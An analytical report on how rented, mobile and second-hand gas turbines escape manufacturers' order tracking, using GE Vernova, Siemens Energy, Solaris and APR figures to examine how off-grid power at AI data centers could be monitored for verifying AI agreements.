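# Rented, mobile and second-hand generators: what gas turbine order tracking misses, and which registries could record it

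## Why turbine orders are watched, and which machines can bypass them

A gas turbine burns fuel to turn a shaft that drives an electric generator. Companies such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy build large turbines to order, and buyers wait years for them. Analysts therefore follow manufacturers' disclosures and commercial order databases to infer where new generating capacity will appear, a practice called order tracking. Because data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) have grown to hundreds of megawatts, a large turbine order may also be an early sign of a large computing site.

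But orders cover only new machines. A company can also rent a generator, buy one used, or install one that a specialist has built from a retired aircraft engine. None of these options requires a new order that identifies the site or the end user (the party whose equipment consumes the power).

### Electricity as a sign of AI computing

The proposal to find AI sites through their power supply comes mainly from research on verification, which is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists ruling out hidden AI data centers as one part of the problem. Electricity is a natural place to look. A large training run, the computation that produces an AI model, can last for months, and the servers draw on average 70 to 80 percent of their rated maximum power throughout, according to *Speed-to-Power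 Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). The load is nearly constant from hour to hour, whereas most commercial buildings use much more power at some times of day than at others.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues described an early version of the method in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). A state would obtain grid data by espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, estimate the calculations performed at a site from the energy reaching it, and compare the result with the agreed limit. As a precedent, they cited economics research that compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption. They expected such coarse measurements to catch only large violations, and they listed data centers sited at power plants among the method's weaknesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of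 Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also argues in favor of the method that even public satellite images show the transmission lines feeding aluminum smelters and other plants with similar power demand, and that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site the method can find, using several sizes measured in H100-equivalents, or computing capacity equal to that number of Nvidia's H100 chips. It estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 10 megawatts (MW). A utility would notice a continuous load of that size but could not tell from the load alone that the customer was running AI. Estimates of the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, and the group also includes smelters, chip factories, paper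 mills, large hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At 1 MW, the candidates include hotels and supermarkets. The method also depends on the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government can withhold.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed monitoring off-grid generation as well as power grids. They put limited weight on it because developers are learning to spread one training run over several distant sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s might occupy 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each would need about 6 MW, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes, which Scher and Thiergart consider too little to be a useful clue. Against a determined state, they would rather track the chips, partly through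 a registry of owners and locations. For domestic regulation, where companies have less ability and less reason to hide, they think watching data centers may be enough. Generator records are most promising for domestic regulation, and for the larger sites.

### What changes when a site makes its own power

A utility can record only the power it delivers, so it records nothing for an islanded site, which has no grid connection in use. If a site generates some of its power behind the meter, on the customer's side of the utility's meter, the utility's figure understates the site's consumption by the amount it generates and uses itself. Koopmanschap and Barten regard off-grid generation as a relatively straightforward form of concealment at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make the arrangement normal. This may be the more lasting difficulty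 for a monitor, because a private power plant is weaker evidence of anything once many ordinary developers have one.

The visible transmission line may be missing too, but the chips still produce heat and the cooling equipment still stands outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, based on a classifier that found every data center above that size in a small sample and missed those below it. They recommend using power data and imagery together because the two are independent, so one may reveal a site that the other misses.

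On-site generation also complicates checks at sites that the monitor already knows. Scher and Thiergart describe power accounting, in which an inspector compares a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. This works only if the inspector measures every source of supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a meter designed to recognize training from the roughly once-a-second rhythm of its power draw. In simulations, the meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested it on measurements from a real multi-chip facility. It too would have to cover every source of supply, because a meter on the utility cable alone would not register power from on-site generators.

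On-site power is still the exception. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, found in June 2026 that the grid served most US data center load. Its report, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), forecast that more than half of each year's additions would be behind the meter by 2028. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, counted about 2 gigawatts (GW) of on-site gas generation operating at data centers worldwide and about 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The planned capacity is spread across 115 projects, almost 90 percent of them in the United States, and some will never be built. The operating figure may be too low. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counts 1.5 GW of mobile turbines at xAI's sites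 near Memphis, which would leave only about 0.5 GW for the rest of the world unless the two counts have different dates or rules.

Buyers bypass new turbine orders mainly to save time. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines and of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions. They value an idle H100 at its market rental price of $2.40 an hour. At that price, a month's delay to a site with 100,000 chips costs about $175 million in lost computing, which would pay for a lot of expensive, inefficient generation. The long wait for turbines gives analysts early warning, because buyers place orders years before delivery, but it also pushes the most impatient buyers toward machines that already exist.

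On-site power also doesn't have to come from gas. In a model by Newkirk and colleagues, solar panels with batteries are the cheapest choice in 85 percent of US locations once the cost of delay is included. A site built that way would not appear in turbine orders. But Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* traced actual equipment deals and permits and found that about 75 percent of the generating equipment it could identify burned natural gas.

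### Converting chips to megawatts

To estimate how much AI computing a generator could power, a monitor needs a figure for power per chip, and the published figures differ. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100-equivalents at 10 MW, or 1.0 kW per chip. Both pairs of researchers cite the same Nvidia datasheet for a server with eight H100s. Rounding probably explains the gap, since Koopmanschap and Barten give their estimates in powers of ten, from 100 chips at 100 kW to 10,000 chips at 10 MW.

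The difference also corresponds to a real one, between what the servers draw and what a builder has to install. Newkirk and colleagues use an average of 7.3 kW and a maximum of 8.5 kW for an eight-chip server. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers, so:

- average server load: 12,500 × 7.3 kW ≈ 91 MW
- maximum server load: 12,500 × 8.5 kW ≈ 106 MW
- design load, after an allowance for cooling and other overhead in hot weather and a 5 percent margin: about 131 MW

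A rate of 1.0 kW per chip is thus close to what the servers consume, and 1.3 kW is close to the capacity the power plant needs. The 1.3 kW rate matches Scher and Thiergart's figure partly by coincidence. Their 130 MW is 10.4 kW per server, which is above the maximum in Newkirk and colleagues' model and appears to be a datasheet maximum with little or no power added for cooling. Still, 1.3 kW is the better rate for counting generators, because builders size a plant for peak demand.

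Both rates are for the H100, which is no longer a new chip. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that rate held, and the power used for cooling fell in proportion, chips two years more advanced would do the work of 100,000 H100s on about 51 MW instead of 130 MW, and chips four years more advanced would need about 20 MW. A monitor who infers computing from generating capacity therefore also has to guess the age of the chips, and a threshold fixed in megawatts allows more computing every year.

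### The machines

Heavy-duty turbines are the large machines in conventional gas power plants, designed from the start for use on the ground. The bigger models, in classes such as F and H, typically deliver around 200 MW or more each. These turbines have the longest waits. Cleanview describes efficient plants built around them as largely unavailable to data center developers, who have turned to smaller equipment.

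An aeroderivative turbine has a core adapted from an aircraft engine, which makes it lighter and more compact. Some manufacturers mount such a turbine and its generator on road trailers. The TM2500+ is the portable version of the fixed LM2500+. GE described it as built around the CF6-6 aircraft engine, transportable on two trailers by road, ship or air, and able to supply up to 31 MW within days. GE Vernova now lists the TM2500 at 34.6 MW, and in March 2025 it launched a low-emission version that runs without water (GE Vernova, 2025). The intended customers include data centers, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova unveils water free mobile aeroderivative gas turbine*. Many aeroderivatives sit on permanent foundations, and some trailer-mounted units, such as those sold by Solar Turbines, use turbines that do not derive from aircraft engines.

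Reciprocating engines burn fuel in cylinders and use pistons to drive the generator. SemiAnalysis puts the engines that data centers are adopting at 0.5 to 20 MW each and counts dozens of suppliers. Jenbacher and Wärtsilä are two of the better-known ones. The number of suppliers alone makes these engines harder to track than heavy-duty turbines, since no small set of order books covers the market.

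The table gives the number of units needed to supply 13 MW and 130 MW, the design loads for about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Each count is the load divided by the unit's output, rounded up, with no spares. The Jenbacher rating comes from Avanza Energy's *How AI Data Centers Are Driving a $42 Billion Onsite Generation Boom*, and the fixed aeroderivative has the same output as its older mobile version.

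| Machine | Output per unit | Units for 13 MW | Units for 130 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | about 200 MW or more | 1, almost unused | 1, partly used |
| Aeroderivative turbine, fixed (LM2500+) | about 31 MW | 1 | 5 |
| Trailer-mounted turbine (TM2500) | 34.6 MW | 1 | 4 |
| Reciprocating engine, largest | 20 MW | 1 | 7 |
| Reciprocating engine (Jenbacher J620) | 3.3 MW | 4 | 40 |
| Reciprocating engine, smallest | 0.5 MW | 26 | 260 |

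Real sites need more capacity than this because turbines lose output in hot weather, and a site without a grid connection must also cover repairs and breakdowns. One spare adds 25% to the capacity of a plant with four TM2500s and 2.5% to that of a plant with 40 Jenbachers. An islanded site with a single heavy-duty turbine would lose all power whenever the turbine stopped, unless a second source could take over. Newkirk and colleagues give their islanded gas plants enough diesel backup to power the facility. Dividing a site's installed capacity by 1.3 kW will therefore tend to overestimate its number of H100s.

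### Four facts about a generator

Some manufacturer recorded an order for almost every generator. When a machine reaches a data center through rental or resale, order tracking usually loses the connection between that original order and the current site. A monitor wants to know four separate facts: that the machine exists, who owns it, who uses its power, and where it runs. Establishing that it exists means identifying a particular machine by its model, output and preferably serial number. The user is the company whose equipment consumes the electricity, even if another company owns and operates the generator.

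A source can settle some of these and leave the rest open. Latitude Media's *Behind the meter generation is picking up traction* reports that VoltaGrid, a Texas power company, and the pipeline operator Energy Transfer announced that they would supply Oracle's data centers with 2.3 GW of off-grid gas power. The announcement identifies the supplier and the user, but an analyst cannot use it to match particular machines to particular sites. Satellite images commissioned by Cleanview showed nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites, but such images cannot show whether xAI bought or leased a given turbine. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers trucked in eight Solar SMT-130 turbines after the local utility told it to expect a wait of many years. The turbines' model, number and site are public, as is the data center's operator, but the turbines' ownership still has to be checked.

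Some facts about a turbine also go out of date faster than others. A heavy-duty turbine on a concrete foundation will probably be in the same place ten years later, but a trailer-mounted one can be working in another state for another customer within days. Its owner and serial number stay the same through such a move, but its user and location change, so a monitor needs to date each entry for those two.

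## What manufacturers' order books and order databases record

Turbine manufacturers publish the best record of new turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (MHI) report each quarter how many gigawatts they have contracted to deliver. They report this for investors, who want to know how busy the factories will be and what prices the turbines will sell for, but seldom need to know where each turbine will run or who will use its power.

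### From reservation to running turbine

A purchase starts as a prospect. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that MHI forecasts its orders by listing likely projects and giving each a probability of success. Outsiders see the resulting total in yen, which also includes service work. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it was already discussing deliveries for 2032 and later. It mentioned demand in Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico but did not name the buyers.

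The customer then pays for a slot reservation, and the manufacturer adds the capacity to a running total. GE Vernova's reservations rose from 56 to 63 GW between April and June 2026. The deposits also appear in its accounts, and partly because of them the company raised its forecast of free cash flow for the year from about $7 billion to about $12 billion. A reservation is therefore a firmer commitment than an expression of interest, but a customer can hold one before it has a gas pipeline or a construction contractor.

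GE Vernova moves a reservation into its order book only when the project has a firm path to its schedule, including pipelines and contractors, according to its chief executive, Scott Strazik. The company publishes the number of units in these firm orders. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports orders for 61 aeroderivatives and 52 heavy-duty turbines in the second quarter of 2026, including 15 from its largest class, the HA. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries also breaks its orders down by country. Of the ten large turbines it booked in the same quarter, four were for the United States and six for Japan.

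Orders and reservations overlap, which makes them easy to miscount. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders during the quarter and shipped 3 GW. With the opening and closing totals, an analyst can work out the rest:

- firm orders: 53 GW closing backlog − 44 GW opening backlog + 3 GW shipped = 12 GW
- firm orders that did not come from converted reservations: 12 GW − 10 GW = 2 GW
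- new reservations: 63 GW closing − 56 GW opening + 10 GW converted = 17 GW

New business therefore came to about 19 GW, which matches the 20 GW GE Vernova announced, allowing for rounding. An analyst who added the 12 GW of firm orders to the 17 GW of new reservations would get 29 GW and count 10 GW a second time, because those turbines were recorded as reservations in an earlier quarter.

Delivery is the last step that manufacturers report regularly, and it comes well before the turbine produces power. GE Vernova shipped 29 gas turbines in the quarter, 16 of them aeroderivatives. Strazik said an aeroderivative might take six months to commission, while a heavy-duty turbine could need another 18 months of work on site. A heavy-duty turbine that left the factory in June 2026 might therefore not run until the end of 2027.

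### How large the order books are

GE Vernova's contracted capacity almost doubled in nine months. The 2025 figures come from MarketBeat's (2026) transcript of the company's January results call.

| End of | Backlog | Slot reservations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 33 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | 40 GW | 43 GW | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 44 GW | 56 GW | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 116 GW |

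Reservations accounted for 34 GW of the increase and the backlog for 20 GW. In January, GE Vernova expected to reach about 100 GW under contract during 2026. It reached that total by the end of March, after signing 21 GW of agreements in a single quarter (GE Vernova, 2026).

The total stood at 122 GW at the end of September (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*, 2026). Strazik told investors on October 28 that turbine orders and slot reservations had slowed (Martucci, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, 2026). New turbine agreements since January came to 52 GW (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026). Subtracting the 21 GW and 20 GW of the first two quarters leaves 11 GW for the third, a little over half the earlier pace.

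Yet in the same quarter, the dollar value of GE Vernova's orders rose 96 percent from a year earlier. Both results can be true because the two figures cover different things. The dollar figure covers the whole company, including grid equipment and services, and counts a reservation only once the customer converts it to an order. The 11 GW covers new turbine agreements, whether orders or reservations. The dollar value of orders can therefore reach a record while new demand weakens, if customers convert many old reservations and sign few new ones.

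One slow quarter is weak evidence that the market has turned. By December, GE Vernova expected to sign 15 to 20 GW in the fourth quarter, above its earlier forecast of at least 13 GW, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* (2026). It also forecast at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, with about 90 GW of that as firm orders in backlog. That would raise the share of firm orders to 60 percent, from 46 percent in June 2026.

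The other two large manufacturers had the following positions at the end of June 2026, as Patel reports them.

| Manufacturer | Backlog | Slot reservations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 63 GW | Heavy-duty and aeroderivative turbines |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 26 GW | Large and industrial turbines |
| MHI | 35 GW | not in this total | Large turbines only (80 units) |

Together they had 157 GW of firm orders, and GE Vernova and Siemens Energy had another 89 GW of reservations. Counting reservations, GE Vernova had the most capacity under contract, but Siemens Energy had more firm orders. These totals leave out Caterpillar's Solar Turbines, Baker Hughes and Ansaldo Energia, an Italian manufacturer that has just returned to the American market. Leaving out Solar Turbines is a serious omission for anyone monitoring data centers, because it made the eight turbines that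 Vantage trucked to its site in Virginia.

### Factory capacity and the length of the queue

Dividing contracted capacity by annual output gives a rough waiting time. GE Vernova planned to raise its quarterly output from about 3 GW to 5 GW starting in July 2026, or 20 GW a year. At that rate, the 116 GW it had under contract in June would take almost six years to build. Siemens Energy expected to ship 15 to 16 GW in its 2026 fiscal year, so its 95 GW would also take about six years. These estimates fall within the four to seven years that Newkirk and colleagues give for a new turbine.

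Both companies are expanding, so the real queues should be shorter than that. GE Vernova aims for 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Siemens Energy plans to raise its annual capacity from about 35 large turbines in fiscal 2026 to about 50 in fiscal 2027, and from about 80 mid-sized turbines in fiscal 2026 to about 100 in fiscal 2028. MHI expects to increase shipments by at least 30 percent by fiscal 2028 and is studying a further expansion to about twice the fiscal 2024 level.

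New customers gain little from the extra output in the short run, because earlier customers have already reserved much of it. GE Vernova said in July that it would be mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of the year, with more than half of its 2031 slots taken. In December, Strazik said that reaching 150 GW under contract would mean selling out through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). MHI plans to deliver the projects it booked from April to June 2026 between 2028 and 2030, and those now under discussion in 2030 or 2031.

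Factory capacity also limits the supply of new generators. The turbines now on order will need major maintenance about every four years if they run continuously, and Strazik expects that work to take up some of GE Vernova's capacity by the middle of the next decade. An analyst who treats all 30 GW as new supply will then overestimate deliveries of new turbines.

Aeroderivative orders are worth counting separately because data centers can put these turbines into service much sooner than others. GE Vernova took orders for 61 in the second quarter and shipped 16, so at that rate the quarter's orders alone would take almost a year to deliver. At the TM2500's 34.6 MW each, the 61 machines would supply about 2.1 GW, enough to power about 1.6 million H100s at 1.3 kW each. (The actual figure may be higher, since the company also sells larger aeroderivatives.) Aeroderivatives made up more than half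 of the units ordered in the quarter but, by this estimate, less than a fifth of the 12 GW of firm orders, so a monitor who follows only total gigawatts will barely notice a surge in them.

Customers often install aeroderivative turbines first and heavy-duty turbines later. Strazik described buyers who will receive their heavy-duty turbines in 2030 or 2031 and put them into service in 2032 or 2033. The same project can therefore appear in the order book twice. If the aeroderivatives leave when the larger turbines start, they would be available for another site, and adding the two orders would overstate the project's final demand.

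### Why published totals disagree

Dollar figures are the least useful for estimating power. GE Vernova's total backlog was $176 billion in June 2026, but half of that was for services. Of the $88 billion of equipment, $41 billion was for electrification products such as transformers and switchgear. The remaining $47 billion, about a quarter of the total backlog, covers wind turbines and other equipment as well as gas turbines.

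ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. If customers ordered the same capacity in both years, the value of orders would rise by almost half. Some of the price increase comes from customers buying a larger share of aeroderivatives, which the company said raised its average price per kilowatt in the second quarter.

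Totals for the whole market are harder to compare, because published figures for orders in 2025 include both 51 GW and more than 100 GW. MHI estimates that customers worldwide ordered 96 GW of turbines for power generation that year. Siemens Energy puts the annual market for all gas turbines above 10 MW at 110 to 120 GW, and its chief executive, Christian Bruch, expects the United States to account for about half. If the same share held in 2025, a world total slightly above 100 GW would include slightly more than 50 GW of American orders. The 51 GW figure may therefore count only American orders, so it need not conflict with the higher one.

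Definitions can change a total almost as much as geography. Some turbines drive compressors or pumps and generate no electricity. Siemens Energy's 73 turbine orders in its latest quarter cover both power generation and the oil and gas industry, whereas MHI's 96 GW covers power generation alone. Counts also differ in whether they include reservations or only firm orders. For GE Vernova's second quarter, including reservations raises the total from 12 GW to 20 GW.

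Forecasts differ even more. MHI expects worldwide orders to average about 70 GW a year over the next five years, compared with Siemens Energy's forecast of 110 to 120 GW. Oil and gas turbines may explain part of the difference, but probably not 40 GW or more a year. The two companies seem to disagree about how long the boom will last, so analysts should not adjust definitions to make the forecasts match.

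Commercial databases try to break these totals down into individual orders. The best known is McCoy Power Reports, which analysts use alongside the market forecast of Gas Turbine World, a trade publication. An individual entry is more useful to a monitor than a company total because it can connect a model to a buyer and a project. But the databases depend on what manufacturers report to them. They cannot identify the customer if the manufacturer withholds the name, or the user of the power if the manufacturer does not yet know who that will be.

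Reservations have been one large gap. Mark Axford, a gas turbine consultant, estimated that 30 GW of them went unreported in 2024. That is plausible, since GE Vernova alone had 29 GW of reservations in September 2025. The company now publishes its total every quarter, which narrows the gap for the market as a whole, but the total does not show which customer holds which slot.

Small turbines are another gap. The databases under-report sales of those between 0.5 and 5 MW, and Siemens Energy's market estimate, which starts at 10 MW, excludes them entirely. That floor makes sense for a study of national power supply, where small machines add little to the total, but it works less well for finding data centers. Three 5 MW turbines, not counting spares, would cover the 13 MW design load of a site with 10,000 H100s, and the estimate would include none of them.

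Manufacturers also have trouble tracking this part of the market. Strazik told analysts that GE Vernova has detailed charts of the industry's heavy-duty capacity for the next six years, but he was less sure how much supply would come from much smaller machines, whose makers are taking advantage of the shortage. Siemens Energy expects more manufacturers to enter the mid-sized segment. As they do, analysts who follow only the three largest companies will track a shrinking share of the equipment that data centers buy.

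### Linking orders to data centers

GE Vernova gives one figure for AI-related demand. In July it said that its contracted capacity came from about 100 customers in 26 countries, with about 80 percent for traditional customers and 20 percent for data centers. Twenty percent of 116 GW is about 23 GW. ServerNews, describing the following quarter, treats the 20 percent as a share of buyers, which would mean about 20 companies and leave the capacity they ordered unknown. GE Vernova's wording suggests a share of capacity.

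Either way, 20 percent is probably too low an estimate of the share of capacity that will serve data centers. Reuters reports that demand from data centers and industrial customers has led utilities to buy gas turbines. A utility counts as a traditional customer even when it needs the turbine for a new data center, and its order may not identify the data center. For grid-connected sites, the utility's own records can supply this information.

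Individual contracts provide the clearest links. Ansaldo agreed to supply eight AE64.3A turbines and their generators to Pacifico Energy for a power project that will support a data center in Texas, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ansaldo returns to the US market with a contract for eight turbines*. These details were available before the first delivery, but a monitor would still need the exact site and the name of the company whose servers will use the power.

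GE Vernova's contract with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, identifies a single site in Ohio with just under 8 GW of demand, enough to supply about 6 million H100s at 1.3 kW per chip. GE Vernova had collected more than half of the contract's value by December 2026, although it does not expect deliveries to increase substantially until 2028 and 2029. Order tracking should provide this kind of early warning, identifying a large site and its customer at least a year before most of the equipment arrives.

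But a customer's plans can change even after it has paid, as this contract shows. In November, SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion charge after revising its procurement plans for data center projects, including the one in Ohio. MarketBeat reports that Strazik said in December the project was moving forward with Kiewit as its construction contractor, and that he declined to comment on SoftBank's arrangements with other manufacturers. The large payment makes an outright cancellation less likely, but it does not guarantee that the site will open on schedule or at its full size, so a monitor should treat the 8 GW as planned capacity until the turbines arrive.

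Crusoe, which develops AI data centers, announced that it had ordered 29 LM2500XPRESS units, a packaged version of GE Vernova's LM2500 aeroderivative turbine. At roughly 35 MW each, they would supply about 1 GW. Crusoe was both the buyer and the intended user, so this one announcement provided an unusually complete record, linking the turbines to AI computing. GE Vernova's quarterly figures would have included the purchase in an aeroderivative total without naming the buyer.

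Even this order may not show where the units will run or who will use their power, because a developer can divide 29 units among several sites and lease a data center to another company. Crusoe has also ordered generators from ProEnergy, which builds them from used aircraft engines. GE Vernova's order book would not include those machines, so the order understates Crusoe's generating capacity.

Joulent secured turbines years before it had customers for their power. An analyst who found its reservation on the day it signed would have learned about the buyer and the future capacity, but not the end user, because there was none yet. More disclosure by the manufacturer would not have helped. Someone would have had to update the record when Joulent found a customer.

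As the queue lengthens, more companies may reserve turbines before they have a customer. A company that expects to find a data center customer by 2031 could miss a slot for that year if it waits to find the customer first. Buyers who commit earlier know less about who will eventually use the power, so reservations give a monitor the longest warning about capacity but often the weakest evidence about its use.

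### What an order establishes, and when

An order is most useful as evidence that a machine will be built, though the machine is only planned until the factory ships it. Manufacturers report large units by class and number, and individual announcements often add the model. But public order data do not normally include serial numbers, so an analyst who later finds a turbine at a data center may not be able to match it to a particular order.

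Some buyers' names are public, usually because the buyer or the manufacturer announced the deal. A named buyer is good evidence of the first owner. The order identifies the user only if the buyer will consume the power itself or has already found a customer who will. The location given ranges from a single site, as with SoftBank, to a country in a quarterly report. All these details describe what the parties intended when they signed.

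How much warning an analyst gets depends mainly on the type of turbine. A heavy-duty turbine reserved in 2026 for shipment in 2031 may not generate power until 2032 or 2033, which is six or seven years' warning. MHI's recent firm orders give two to four years' warning before delivery. An aeroderivative already in the factory's queue may give only about a year, plus about six months for commissioning.

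Manufacturers publish their order figures weeks after a quarter ends. GE Vernova published its June figures on July 22 and its September figures on October 28, and Siemens Energy and MHI held their summer briefings in early August. A contract signed at the start of a quarter may not appear in the public totals for about four months. This delay matters little for a turbine due in 2031, but a rental company can move a trailer-mounted turbine to a new customer in far less time.

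## Rental fleets of mobile turbines

APR Energy (2026), a rental company in Jacksonville, Florida, advertises mobile turbines that can be running at a customer's site within 30 to 90 days, compared with the two to five years it says permanent grid infrastructure typically takes. APR is a private company owned by Fortress Investment Group, so it can choose what to publish about its fleet.

Solaris Energy Infrastructure, in Houston, has more capacity, and its fleet is easier to study because the company is publicly traded. It was an oilfield services company until 2024, when it changed its name and bought Mobile Energy Rentals, a small power equipment business, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*. Hunterbrook, a news outlet with an investment affiliate, infers from Solaris's 2025 annual filing that xAI has provided most of Solaris's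 power revenue.

### What the customer receives

A trailer-mounted turbine needs a lot of other equipment before it can supply a data center. Solaris Power Solutions' *Master Equipment Rental Agreement* (2026) with Hatchbo covers turbines and their selective catalytic reduction units, which remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. A working plant also needs gas pipelines, power lines and meters, and the customer can ask for transformers, switchgear and batteries. An analyst studying satellite images therefore can't assume that every trailer or container holds a turbine.

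Fleets contain turbines of several sizes. Cleanview reports nearly 60 turbines totalling 1.5 GW at xAI's sites near Memphis, an average of about 25 MW each, so some must be smaller than the 34.6 MW TM2500. APR does not name its models, but the eight turbines it bought in January 2026 raised its capacity from 850 MW to over 1.1 GW, or by at least 31 MW each. They could plausibly be TM2500s, since eight of those would have brought the total to 1,127 MW.

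APR's 30 to 90 days is much shorter than the six months that GE Vernova's chief executive gave for commissioning a new aeroderivative turbine, but it applies only when a rental turbine is available. Hatchbo signed its contract in February 2026 for rentals that could not begin before January 2027.

The rental company often also runs the turbines. APR operates its own fleet. Solaris Energy Infrastructure and Hatchbo agreed to negotiate a power contract under which Solaris would install, operate and maintain the turbines and obtain the permits. In July 2026, Solaris bought Global Energy Services Alliance, which installs, repairs and operates power plants. Solaris now also runs plants that other companies own, so finding its staff at a site is only weak evidence that it owns the turbines there.

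### Counting a fleet

Solaris publishes several capacity figures that measure different things. It operated only about 150 MW in the third quarter of 2024, according to Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2025). Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2026) reported that an average of about 760 MW earned revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and about 780 MW in the fourth. The Energy Mag's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Signs 600 MW Power Contract, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026) reports that this average rose to about 910 MW in the first quarter of 2026, while "pro forma" capacity, which includes machines that Solaris has yet to receive, reached 3,100 MW.

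By September, Solaris had more than 2 GW under long-term agreements with three technology companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is SEI Stock Rising Today?* (2026). William Zartler, the company's chairman, gave the latest figures on its November call with investors, saying that Solaris was operating 1 GW of its own capacity and another 3 GW belonging to others (Benzinga, *Solaris Energy Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

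| Measure | Date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Earning revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | about 760 MW |
| Earning revenue | Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 780 MW |
| Earning revenue | First quarter of 2026 | about 910 MW |
| Owned and operating | November 2026 | about 1,000 MW |
| Owned or on order | Spring 2026 | about 3,100 MW |
| Under long contracts with three technology companies | September 2026 | more than 2,000 MW |
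| Operated for other owners | November 2026 | about 3,000 MW |

Solaris's working fleet grew by about a third in a year, from 760 to 1,000 MW. Comparing the 760 MW that Solaris operated in 2025 with the 4 GW it operated in November 2026 would suggest fivefold growth, but most of the difference is other companies' equipment, some of which may be in permanent power plants.

Of the 3,100 MW, 910 MW earned revenue in early 2026, leaving about 2,190 MW. Some of this was probably in transit, under repair or awaiting installation, but most of it was probably still on order. At the end of 2025, Solaris Energy Infrastructure listed $851.9 million of commitments to buy generating equipment, with $655.9 million due in 2026 and the rest by the end of 2028. Capacity on order is less certain than capacity already delivered because Solaris can cancel these purchases, although it would owe between 5 and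 90 percent of the remaining price, depending on when it did so.

Contracts cover machines that are already running as well as machines on order, so adding contracted capacity to fleet size would count some machines twice. Solaris describes its customer contracts as a backlog of more than $16 billion, but this differs from a manufacturer's backlog because much of it is for years of future service from turbines that Solaris may already own.

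Joint ownership can also distort the count. A partner holds 49.9 percent of Stateline, a Solaris joint venture that will supply about 900 MW to an AI data center. If the 3,100 MW includes all of Stateline, Solaris's share of the fleet is about 2,650 MW. Solaris's February release names neither the partner nor the data center. Hunterbrook reports that Solaris supplied the turbines at Colossus 2, xAI's second data center near Memphis, so xAI is the likely user of Stateline's power.

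Fleet totals can also help check other evidence. Solaris was operating about 1 GW of its own capacity for all its customers in November 2026, but Cleanview counted 1.5 GW of mobile turbines at xAI's sites alone. If both figures are right, at least a third of xAI's mobile capacity came from outside Solaris's own fleet. APR supplies what it describes as one of the world's largest AI data centers, but has not named the customer.

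APR also did not state in its announcement whether its eight additional turbines were new or used. This matters for any count of the whole market. New turbines would have added to the world's supply and appeared earlier in a manufacturer's order figures. If APR bought them used, an analyst who added its new total to an older figure for the seller would count them twice.

Together, the two companies have about 4.2 GW of capacity, including what Solaris has on order. That is small compared with the largest recent deals. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity in the first part of 2026, and that Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines at one campus in Armstrong County. The two companies' total is also less than 4 percent of the 114 GW of on-site gas generation that BloombergNEF counted as planned for data centers.

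Rental companies have a much larger share of the capacity already operating. Solaris has 1 GW in operation and APR has 1.1 GW, which together roughly equal the 2 GW of on-site gas generation that BloombergNEF found operating at data centers worldwide. The comparison is rough because both companies also serve other customers and BloombergNEF's count may be too low. But the two companies' figures also leave out other companies that rent turbines in the United States and abroad, so rented machines probably supply a substantial part of the on-site gas power that data centers use today.

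### The order behind a rented turbine

The manufacturer's original order for a rented turbine usually lists the rental company or an earlier owner as the buyer. The order may also be several years old and predate the present user's need for power.

Under the Hatchbo contract, for example, Solaris can supply either a new turbine from the factory or one released from an earlier contract. A used turbine must be less than five years old when it reaches Solaris's storage site. One that arrives in 2027 could date from 2022, and its original buyer would have ordered it even earlier. An analyst who searched recent orders for Hatchbo's turbines could miss it.

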